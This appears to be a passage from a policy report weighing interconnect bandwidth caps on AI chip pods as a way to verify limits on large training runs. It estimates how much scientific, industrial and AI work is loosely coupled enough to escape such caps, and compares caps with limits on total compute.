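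*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* goes further by proposing to limit only the output that a permitted calculation cannot account for. The verifier would pick outputs at random, and someone would rerun the declared calculation on the recorded inputs to see how well it predicted them. Some scientific programs should do very well on this test. The EXSCALATE docking program is repeatable, so a rerun would explain terabytes of its output almost completely. A simulation whose results differ slightly from run to run would leave more unexplained.

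### A looser cap for declared scientific pods

The most direct solution is a higher cap for pods that do scientific work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's negotiated thresholds could allow this, and Scher and Thiergart suggest extra oversight for pods that handle large data such as images.

A cap that let genome data through would have to allow a full genome pod 360 MB/s at NIG's speed, which is 27 times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-bandwidth training of a Llama-sized model. At that level, the quantity of traffic would no longer distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Lucid's cap has the same trade-off, because the slowdown it imposes falls in proportion as the cap rises. If every rack could receive enough data for genome analysis, the brief's lower bound on the slowdown would drop from 350-fold to about 220-fold at NIG's speed, or about 35-fold at NVIDIA's.

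The verifier would therefore need other evidence about what the pod was doing. Scher and Thiergart's report describes one possible source as a separate mechanism. Inspectors would see an operator's code for a limited time and record how much power the chips draw and how much data they move while it runs. After the inspectors left, software would check that the chips' behavior still matched the recording. This suits a genome center that runs the same program for months. A research group that rewrites its simulation every week would have to let the inspectors back in each time the pattern changed. Earlier studies have classified computing jobs from such measurements, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier.

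Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of as few as 5,000 chips in different places might combine for a large training run, so an agreement would probably also need to limit the total number of exempt scientific pods in each country. Somebody would then have to decide which laboratories got them.

### Pods that accept only inference requests

Some designs exclude scientific programs no matter how little data they need. A parameter sweep that returns a few numbers an hour would fit under any of the caps, but Lucid's inference-only rule would prevent users from starting one. A scientist could use a model in the pod to direct a simulation, but the simulation would run on a machine outside the pod, as a web search would.

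According to the brief, text generation, classification and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) should adapt with little trouble. That is some reason to think that scientific models that operators could serve in the same way would adapt too.

RAND's secure data centers have a similar restriction, but its purpose is to protect the models inside. They run fixed software with limited connections. RAND acknowledges that this makes them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

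MIRI's system could restrict chips to approved models and their supporting software. The approved list could in principle include a widely used genome or docking program. The approver would need to be sure that the program did only what its developers claimed, and would have to check each new version too.

### What has run on real hardware

Of these exceptions, only the hourly total has been part of a working prototype, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran on their four A100s. Their software raised alarms but did not hold traffic back, and it ran on machines that the operator controlled, which they say makes it trivial to fake. They did not build the trusted server or the exceptions for rare bursts that they suggest for loading models.

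They also report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits bandwidth for a single tray, one of the slim servers that make up a rack. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Such a device could probably also open windows or treat the two directions differently, but a prototype for one tray falls far short of showing that a limit would hold across a data center whose owner is trying to get around it.

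The other ideas are still proposals. Lucid's brief announces a trial of its design at a partner's data center. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site for testing which combinations of safeguards survive attack, and at what cost. The scheme for limiting unexplained output includes a plan for a prototype. None of these groups has reported running a genome pipeline, a renderer or a seismic program behind a capped link to measure how long the chips sit idle.

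## How much of legitimate demand is loosely coupled?

Exceptions to a cap are worth designing only if a good deal of legitimate computing would use them. Supercomputer centers often publish how many nodes their jobs used, but rarely how much data those nodes exchanged. The usual stand-in for loosely coupled work is therefore the one-node job, which exchanges no data with other nodes. The share of computing done in one-node jobs ranges from under 2% at one center to about 97% at another, largely because the two centers bought their machines for different work.

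### Most jobs are small, but large jobs do most of the computing

Centers count both jobs and node-hours, where a node-hour is one node working for one hour. Suppose 90 researchers each run a job on one node for an hour, and ten others each run a job on 12 nodes for three hours. The one-node jobs make up 90% of all jobs but only 20% of the computing, because they use 90 node-hours and the larger jobs use 360. Node-hours are the better guide to the harm a cap would do, because they measure how much computing users stand to lose.

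*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) examined the supercomputers that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offers to researchers across the country. In the first nine months of 2017, one-node jobs made up more than 60% of the jobs but only 21% of the computing, measured in processor-hours adjusted for each machine's speed. Their share of the computing was 5% in late 2011.

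That fourfold rise probably overstates the shift towards independent work. Kraken, which had run many of the program's largest jobs, was retired in 2014. Some of that work probably moved to Blue Waters, a supercomputer that the study did not count. Newer nodes also had more and faster cores, so a job that once needed several nodes could fit on one. Two of the newer systems let several jobs share a node, which made them more convenient for small jobs.

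The Blue Waters supercomputer at the University of Illinois specialized in very large simulations. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2017) covers about 4.5 million jobs that ran there between 2013 and 2016. One-node jobs took less than 2% of the node-hours. The largest 3% of jobs took 90% of the time on the nodes without GPUs, and the largest 7% took 90% of the time on the GPU nodes.

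Much of this work did need fast links. Simakov and colleagues found that the programs with the heaviest network traffic averaged more than 1 GB/s in both directions combined, over a thousand times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for a node.

### Centers that specialize in small jobs

The computing center of IN2P3, the French national institute for nuclear and particle physics, is at the other extreme. It is built for high-throughput computing, and its users mostly submit large batches of small jobs. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains records of all 44.7 million jobs from 2024. The part of the cluster that restricts each job to a single machine ran 99.5% of the jobs and provided 96.6% of the processor time. Users typically requested one or a few processor cores per job.

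The center set aside only 16 of its 312 machines for jobs that span several nodes, so physicists with large coupled simulations had good reason to run them elsewhere. One group of users submitted more than a third of all jobs but used less than a fifth of the processor time.

The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) serves a wider range of users. Its Owens cluster ran 36 million jobs between 2016 and 2025, and 96.6% of them used one node or less, according to OSC's *Owens cluster history by the numbers*. A single project, in which the food company Mars assembled genomes, submitted 9.3% of the jobs. These figures do not include the share of computing used by jobs of one node or less, which could be small, as the example with 100 researchers shows.

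### GPU clusters

A cap would apply to AI chips, but ordinary processors did most of the work at IN2P3 and on Owens, so Perlmutter provides better evidence. It is a supercomputer at NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main computing center for open science, and 1,792 of its nodes have four A100 GPUs each. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 jobs run on these nodes in March 2025. Of these, 64,183 (85%) used one node. These single-node jobs lasted about 55 minutes on average.

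Those jobs add up to roughly 59,000 node-hours. The GPU nodes could have supplied 1.33 million node-hours that month, so one-node jobs took about 4% of capacity. NERSC's *Perlmutter Utilization* (2026), a staff working page, reports average use of 82.7% in early 2026. If use was similar in March 2025, one-node jobs took about 5% of the node-hours used.

This is a minimum, because Cankur and colleagues left out staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that hardly used their GPUs. The study included 11,500 larger jobs, which typically ran for about two hours. They would have had to average about 45 nodes each to fill the rest of the machine. That is possible at a center that encourages very large jobs, but it is high enough to suggest that the real one-node share was above 5%.

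The newest figures from a cluster that trained AI models are more lopsided. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used in early 2025 to adapt large language models for medicine. One-node jobs made up 76.9% of the jobs but 1.8% of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of the jobs and 73.3% of the time. The paper cites studies from 2019 and 2025 that found the same pattern on other large AI clusters, so the pattern has probably held for years. However, it reflects AI development and is not direct evidence about genome analysis or rendering.

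Academic GPU clusters run a broader mix of work than most company clusters, according to *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which studied one academic cluster. Many companies specialize their clusters for tasks such as training or serving models.

| Machine | Main users | One-node share of jobs | One-node share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Waters, 2013–2016 | Researchers with very large simulations | – | under 2% |
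| NSF national systems, 2017 | US researchers in all fields | over 60% | 21% |
| Owens, 2016–2025 | Ohio universities and companies | 96.6% | – |
| IN2P3, 2024 | Particle physicists and astrophysicists | over 99% | about 97% |
| Perlmutter GPU nodes, March 2025 | US energy and physics researchers | 85% | at least 4–5% (estimate) |
| SAKURAONE, early 2025 | One language-model project | 76.9% | 1.8% |

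### Why one-node jobs are an imperfect measure

Fast networks are expensive, so a center that buys one wants jobs that use it. In 2024 NERSC charged half price for GPU jobs on 128 nodes or more (Hartman-Baker 2024, *Big Jobs Discount, Retroactive to January Now on Perlmutter*). OSG, by contrast, warns users of the Open Science Pool that larger requests match fewer machines and wait longer. A researcher with a thousand independent tasks might therefore run the same calculation as one 128-node job at NERSC but as a thousand small jobs on the pool.

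The largest drug-screening campaigns show how far off the job counts can be. The European campaign ran in jobs of 32 nodes each, and the American one used more than 27,000 GPUs at once. Both were embarrassingly parallel, but an analyst who counted only one-node jobs as loosely coupled would classify them as tightly coupled. The same analyst would count the seismic experiment on Amazon's cloud as loosely coupled because each shot ran alone on one machine, even though the results of every shot in a batch had to be combined before the next iteration could start.

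As chips get faster, the same job also needs fewer of them. On Blue Waters' GPU nodes, jobs of 65 to 128 nodes used more time than jobs of any other size. Each node had one GPU with a peak speed of 1.31 trillion operations per second, whereas Konishi and colleagues measured 43 trillion on each H100 in a standard benchmark. Four H100s could therefore do the arithmetic of 128 such nodes. Few of the jobs used more than 1 GB of memory per GPU, so their GPU data would also fit on four H100s. A calculation that counted as a large, tightly coupled job in 2015 could now run inside one server with room to spare. But many researchers use faster machines to run bigger simulations.

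For a cap on pods, the share of work that fits in one pod matters more than the share that fits on one node. SAKURAONE's nodes have eight GPUs each, so a pod of the size Scher and Thiergart propose would hold 16 nodes. Jobs of up to 16 nodes took 26.7% of the GPU time, about 15 times the share of one-node jobs. Most centers do not publish their figures in a form that allows this calculation.

Node-hours also count chips that jobs reserve but hardly use. On Perlmutter, every job gets all four GPUs in a node, and 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of them. On SAKURAONE, the typical one-node job kept its GPUs 23% busy, compared with 98% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that on another GPU cluster, half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPUs' processing units on average. One-node jobs therefore do less computing than their node-hours suggest.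 Konishi and colleagues attribute the low use partly to preparation and evaluation tasks that spend most of their time on CPUs or on reading and writing files. A slow link would make a GPU that already waits for files wait much longer.

### Commercial demand and the limits of field labels

There is much less public data on commercial computing. OSC's *By the Numbers* reports that commercial clients accounted for 36 million (11%) of the 323 million core-hours used by the center's clients in fiscal year 2025. The natural sciences accounted for 59% of use and engineering and technology for 31%. Twenty industrial organizations in one state are a small and probably unusual sample, because a company with steady needs is more likely to own its machines or rent them from a cloud provider.

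Some commercial users are also far larger than the academic centers that publish statistics. Wētā used about 1.25 billion processor-hours to render the final shots of one *Avatar* film, nearly four times the 331 million core-hours that OSC's clusters supplied in a year. Pixar's 153,000 cores would provide about four times OSC's annual total if they ran all year. Adding a few studios to the academic statistics could therefore raise the uncoupled share considerably.

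Most industries do both loosely and tightly coupled work, so a breakdown by industry would be of limited help. An oil company images independent seismic shots and also simulates the flow of fluids through a whole reservoir. A carmaker may run hundreds of small crash simulations to compare designs, then one very detailed simulation that needs many nodes working together. Film rendering, finance and chip design testing are closer to uniformly loosely coupled.

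Scientific field is no more reliable as a guide to coupling. NERSC breaks down its 2024 computing by the government office that sponsored it: 40% for basic energy sciences, 20% for high-energy physics, and 12% each for nuclear physics, fusion, and biological and environmental research. High-energy physics includes the analysis of separate particle collisions, the kind of work that fills IN2P3's cluster. It also includes simulations of the force that holds quarks together, in which neighboring nodes must exchange data constantly. Two programs for such simulations, Chroma and MILC, were among the five that used the most time on Blue Waters. The 20% share is therefore almost no help in estimating how much of that computing would need fast links.

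### One-node jobs can still move a lot of data

Even a perfect count of uncoupled jobs would not include staging traffic. IN2P3's jobs hardly communicate with each other, but most of them read from and write to the center's shared file systems. *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (2025) examined five months of records from PanDA, the software that distributes many particle-physics jobs around the world. Most jobs used a few thousand seconds of processor time. Many datasets were a few gigabytes, but a significant number were tens or hundreds of gigabytes. One dataset can supply many jobs, so these sizes do not translate directly into data per job. But a single-core job that read 2 GB and computed for 5,000 seconds would need 400 KB/s, more than three times what the strictest cap allows an entire pod.

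Blue Waters allows a rough estimate for a whole machine. Traffic on its largest file system peaked at 10 PB in a month, an average of 3.9 GB/s, or about 144 KB/s for each of the machine's 26,864 nodes. Jones and colleagues found that reads and writes were about equal on average, so a pod of 128 such nodes would have needed about 9 MB/s in each direction, over 70 times the strictest cap.

A modern pod would need far more if its programs moved as many bytes per unit of work. Judging by the H100 benchmark, 128 H100s have about 40% of the peak arithmetic speed of all of Blue Waters. They have only about 12% of its memory bandwidth, which may be the better comparison, since Cankur and colleagues found that memory limited the speed of 81% of the jobs on Perlmutter. Scaling the file traffic by these two percentages gives the following needs:

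| Capped group | Traffic at Blue Waters' peak-month rate | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pod of 128 H100s | 230–800 MB/s each way | 1,800–6,400 times 125 KB/s |
| Node of 2 H100s | 7–25 MB/s in total | 7–25 times 1 MB/s |
| Rack of 72 H100s | 130–450 MB/s each way | 1–3.6 times 125 MB/s |

These figures are probably too high for a typical month, and much of the traffic may have been temporary files or saved progress that a capped pod could keep in its own storage. The traffic also seems to have come from a minority of users, because 90% of jobs spent only about 0.04% of their running time on file operations. Blue Waters also ran little loosely coupled work. On the NSF systems, however, Simakov and colleagues found that the rates at which jobs read, wrote and opened files did not depend on job size, so there is little reason to assume that one-node jobs are lighter on storage than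 large ones.

### A range from 5% to 60%

The statistics do not support a single estimate, but they allow a wide range for research and industrial computing other than AI development. Suppose a fraction w of this computing runs at places that resemble IN2P3, where 97% of it has no coupling traffic. The rest runs on machines with fast networks, where a share s does not. The uncoupled share of the total is then

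97% × w + s × (1 − w).

For the low end, the formula gives 5%, with s at 4%, the minimum for Perlmutter, and w at 1%. The value of w comes from the NSF program, in which high-throughput systems did about a hundredth as much computing as conventional supercomputers. This w is almost certainly too low, because Simakov and colleagues counted only the small part of the Open Science Pool's work that came through the NSF program's application process.

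For the high end, s is 21%, the NSF figure for 2017, and w is 50%, so the formula gives 59%. A w of 50% assumes that render farms, chip-testing farms, genome centers and physics clusters together do as much computing as all the machines with fast networks. The size of the film and chip-design farms makes this conceivable, but the assumption isn't based on a measurement.

For computing on AI chips alone, the lower part of the range is more likely. IN2P3 had only 72 GPUs, and the largest known render and chip-testing farms use ordinary processors. A cap on whole pods would raise the estimate again, because some jobs that span several nodes would fit inside one pod.

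To estimate how much of this work also fits under each cap, we need a further assumption about the number of bytes it moves. The middle column below is a judgment based on the examples in earlier sections, assuming that every chip is busy and the programs are redesigned only slightly.

| Cap | Assumed part of uncoupled work that runs at full speed | Share of all the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 125 KB/s per pod | 5–25% | under 1% to 15% |
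| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s per node | 10–75% | under 1% to 44% |
| Lucid Computing, 125 MB/s per rack | 60–95% | 3% to 56% |

The legitimate demand that fits under the strictest cap consists mainly of parameter sweeps, Monte Carlo simulations and careful docking runs that return only a few numbers. The range for the 1 MB/s cap is wide because a node may have two GPUs or 72. Lucid's looser limit allows almost everything except work such as genome analysis at full speed, but its inference-only rule would cut the last row to nearly zero.

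The third column multiplies one uncertain range by another, so its upper figures are no more reliable than the guess that half of all this computing happens at throughput centers. The middle column would be easier to improve. IN2P3's records include the number of bytes each job wrote to disk, though the staff never checked those values, but not the number of bytes each job read. A center that logged both, along with each job's network traffic, could replace the assumed percentages with measured ones for its own users.

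## Which AI work is just as loosely coupled, and what follows from that?

An interconnect cap limits data transfer regardless of its purpose, so it affects AI work that moves few bytes per hour of computing as little as it affects a parameter sweep. Caps target pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, because pods that share a pretraining run must combine their gradients every few seconds. Much other work on AI models has no such step or can keep it inside one pod.

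### What crosses the boundary

Serving a model to users is the clearest case. Each pod holds its own copy of the model and only text enters or leaves, so the number of copies running at once depends on the supply of chips and very little on the links between pods. *The finances of AI*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and testing code. Agents in different pods can also cooperate by sending each other text, since a thousand-word message takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 125 KB/s.

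Synthetic data is text that one model generates so that another can learn from it. Producing it creates the same pattern of network traffic as serving, with short prompts going in and long answers coming out. Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply that a pod of 128 H100s generates about 8,000 tokens, or 17 KB, per second. During Meta's training run, each pod processed about 21,000 tokens per second, so generating a given amount of text took about 2.6 times as much chip time as training on it. If a developer trained a Llama-sized model entirely on text from another Llama-sized model, nearly three-quarters of the chip time would go into generating the text, which even the strictest interconnect cap would not slow. That share would be lower on newer systems, which generate text much faster, and higher if the developer generated several drafts and kept only the best one.

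Evaluations test a model on a set of independent problems, and a pod can return each score in a few bytes. However, each new version of the model has to enter the pod before the test can start, so high-speed windows every 48 hours would be too infrequent for a developer who wanted to test several versions a day.

A hyperparameter sweep trains many small models with different settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, to find which work best. Each run receives and returns only a few numbers, so the training text is the larger load. If chip time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the Llama figures imply that one H100 could train a billion-parameter model on about 67,000 tokens, or 142 KB, per second. The 128 models in a pod can and should all read the same text, so that only the settings differ. During a window, a pod could load 100 billion tokens, about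 210 GB, through a 400-gigabit link in four seconds, which would be enough to occupy its GPUs for 17 days.

A single pod can also train a larger model from start to finish. For a Llama-sized model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that text would enter the pod at about 45 KB/s, and the finished model would leave once. The cap would not slow this, but Meta's run used about 120 such pods, so one pod would need a year to do what Meta's cluster did in three days.

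On the same assumptions, a pod could train a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on about eight trillion tokens in 90 days. That takes 276,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $415,000 to $830,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for a similar chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The training text would be about 18 TB, which would take more than four years to transfer at 125 KB/s but could be sent in high-speed windows totaling six minutes.

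Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks and then adjusting its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and the attempts are independent. However, the pods that generate them should use a recent version of the model, so they have to receive the adjusted model. At Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s, a Llama-sized model would arrive in under two hours, but under the strictest cap each new version would have to wait for the next high-speed window.

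Adjusting the model is harder to spread over many pods. On the Llama figures, one pod can train on text about as fast as two or three pods can write it. If a hundred pods wrote attempts, a single adjusting pod could keep up only if the developer discarded all but about one attempt in 40. Otherwise several pods would have to share the adjusting and pool their gradients, and a cap on interconnect blocks that traffic.

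The table gives the traffic for a pod of 128 H100s. Except in the sweep, the model is the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Work | Steady traffic | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Up to 85 KB/s in or 17 KB/s out | Model in, once |
| Writing synthetic data | 17 KB/s out | Model in, once |
| Evaluations | No more than serving | Each new version of the model in |
| Sweep of billion-parameter models | Almost none | 210 GB of text in, once |
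| Training one model in one pod | 45 KB/s in | Finished model out, once |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 17 KB/s out | Adjusted model in, after each update |
| Pretraining across pods, for comparison | 131 GB/s each way | – |

### What the proposers concede

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training could come to consist mostly of inference. A developer might spend most of its computing on generating high-quality synthetic data and only a small fraction on adjusting the model. A cap would not prevent a developer from generating this data, and they accept that the cap might then do little to slow training.

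How little depends on the fraction. Suppose that writing takes a share f of a project's chip time when there is no cap, and that a cap slows the rest a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart intended. If the two stages take turns, the project takes

f + 100 × (1 − f)

times as long as before. With 75% of the chip time spent on writing, it takes about 26 times as long. With 90% it takes 11 times as long, and with 99% only twice as long. A cap therefore keeps most of its force until the adjusting shrinks to around a hundredth of the work, or until one pod can do all of it.

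Better algorithms could bring about the second case. Scher and Thiergart note that the computing needed to reach a dangerous level of ability may fall over time, which would weaken any cap aimed at large runs. They also say that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference and post-training, including reinforcement learning.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that the gap in traffic between training and inference exists mainly for pretraining that adjusts all of a model's parameters, and that caps may not work against other methods. Their examples are reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. They did not analyze either in detail.

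By a rough calculation, LoRA seems to matter most when combined with reinforcement learning. If the numbers LoRA adds amount to 1% of the model, pods that pooled gradients at every step would still need 1.3 GB/s each, about 10,000 times the strictest cap. But an update would be only 8.1 GB, which would take 18 hours to send at 125 KB/s, just over two hours at 1 MB/s and about a minute at 125 MB/s. A developer could send every pod a new version of the model each day without waiting for a window.

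### How developers divide their computing

The public evidence on how AI companies use their chips comes mostly from financial reports, so it measures spending rather than computation. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3% of $216 million at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at its competitor MiniMax, each over a 12-month period that ended in 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

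These percentages have wide margins of error. MiniMax's video model alone could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving that model out lowers the company's share to about 12%. The percentages also include post-training, so the percentages for pretraining alone are lower.

Not all of the remainder can be counted as loosely coupled, however, because companies run experiments at many scales. Epoch AI describes "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for the final run, and the larger of these may well span several pods. An unreleased model may also have needed as large a run as a released one. None of the three companies has published how much of the remainder is loosely coupled.

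Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least 66%. The filing does not list spending on large training runs separately. If final runs took the same share of the 66% as they did at the other three companies, they would account for about 6% to 15% of Anthropic's total computing bill.

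The size of the final training run does not always track progress either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although its development probably took more when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5 did.

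### Why low cost and limited reach go together

A cap on interconnect barely slows a drug-screening group because the group's chips barely communicate, and it barely slows an AI developer generating synthetic data for the same reason. A critic of caps can therefore argue that no setting of the cap separates the two. Lowering it until it hampered synthetic data generation would also hamper serving models to users, since both send text at similar rates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their method cannot even distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

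Lucid's inference-only rule would stop sweeps, single-pod training and most scientific work, but it would still allow synthetic data generation and attempts at tasks, because a user obtains both by sending requests to a model.

The critic can add that AI developers now use inference to do some of their research. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This is the company's own count, and writing code is only part of research, but a cap would not restrict that part. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so more pretraining may fit under a given cap in the future.

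Defenders of caps can reply that the aim was always narrower. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a pretraining run as a rough proxy for risk, and their cap is a way of verifying that nobody carries out a very large one. Pretraining can also matter more than its small share of spending suggests. Companies run many of their experiments to decide how to train the next large model, and those experiments lose much of their value if nobody can train it. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also start from a pretrained model.

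Defenders can also narrow the exceptions by letting data in, but not out, during high-speed windows. A pod that had adjusted a full Llama-sized model would then need 75 days to send it to other pods over the capped link, while serving would be unaffected. LoRA would avoid much of this delay because its updates are small.

The disagreement depends largely on how far developers can improve existing models without a new, larger pretraining run. If those gains soon run out, a cap could hold back the most capable systems even though it affected only a small part of the industry's computing. If they continue for years, a cap would mainly change the direction of progress. GPT-5 is some evidence for the critics' view, since its developer released it as an improvement after a smaller final training run. Spending figures can't settle the question, because they show what companies paid for when no cap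 was in force.

Defenders do not have to rely on the cap alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI computing:

- security features built into the chips
- taps that copy the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
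- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each of these could in principle cover work that a cap misses. For example, if operators had to declare what each pod did, taps could show that a pod declared as serving customers was writing training data. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The other three need less preparation but depend on people being willing to talk or unable to hide what they know.

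### What a limit on total compute would do instead

Some of the critics' objections would not apply to a limit on total compute, meaning the number of chips or the hours they run. Such a limit would cover synthetic data generation, sweeps and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, because they all use chip time. It would also cover every scientific and industrial workload that runs on those chips.

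The next table gives each job's speed, as a share of its unrestricted speed, under Scher and Thiergart's cap and under a hypothetical rule that halves everyone's chip-hours. It leaves out high-speed windows.

| Work on pods of 128 GPUs | Cap of 125 KB/s | Chip-hours halved |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation that returns only totals | 100% | 50% |
| Careful drug docking on V100s, result files only | 100% | 50% |
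| Writing synthetic data with a Llama-sized model | 100% | 50% |
| Seismic inversion of the example survey | 14% | 50% |
| Pretraining a Llama-sized model across pods | 1% at most | 50% |
| Genome analysis at the speed NIG measured | 0.03% | 50% |

The strictest cap does the most harm to genome analysis and seismic imaging, and a total limit would harm them far less. A total limit would be worse for simulations and docking, which the cap barely affects.

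Halving chip-hours would not stop a large pretraining run either. A developer could take twice as long over it or cut other work instead. If final training runs use only 10% to 23% of a company's research computing, there would be plenty of other work to cut. A limit on total chip-hours would have to be very tight, or apply to particular companies, to prevent the runs that a cap targets.

A uniform cut would also probably take more than half of its chip-hours from organizations outside the five leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest includes other companies' AI products, science and industry.

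A government could exempt scientific users, but somebody would have to check their work, as with a looser cap for scientific pods. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which each data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, which a cap with an inspected switch doesn't require. The verifier reruns samples of the work in a data center that both sides trust, then checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

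Baker and colleagues would limit this kind of oversight to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The example seismic survey, which uses 2,048 GPUs for eight days, would fall below that threshold. Eni's supercomputer, which has nearly 14,000 accelerators, could easily exceed it with the company's ordinary seismic work.
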